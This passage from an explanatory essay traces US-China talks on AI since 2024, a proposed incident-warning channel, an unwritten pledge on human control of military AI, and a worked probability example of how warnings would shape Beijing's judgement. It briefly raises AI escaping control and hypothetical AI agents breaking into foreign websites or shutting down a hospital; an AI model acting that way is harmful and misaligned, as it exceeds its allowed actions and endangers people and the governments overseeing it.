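"Race" describes the companies better than the US and Chinese governments. There is strong evidence that Beijing wants to be a leading AI power, but only weak evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

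### The dialogue since September 2026

Earlier talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials came to discuss AI that escaped control, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A follower would predictably react this way while its rival is restricting its access to chips.

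Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the talks candid and constructive.

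Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warnings, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Details have been slow to follow. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into foreign websites would be likely to prompt a warning.

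Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

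Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI take major military action on its own, which goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Because the promise is unwritten and was reported by only one side, the two countries could easily disagree about what counts as major. The warning channel does not appear to be working yet.

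A working channel could prevent Beijing from making the dangerous mistake of treating an accident as a deliberate attack. Suppose American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that it was deliberate. If the United States would send a warning after 80% of real accidents, and a false one to cover 30% of deliberate attacks, a warning should lower Beijing's estimate to about 27%, and silence should raise it to about 78%. If slow reporting meant that only 40% of accidents led to a warning, the estimate would be 43% after a warning and 54% after silence, so Beijing would learn very little from the channel.
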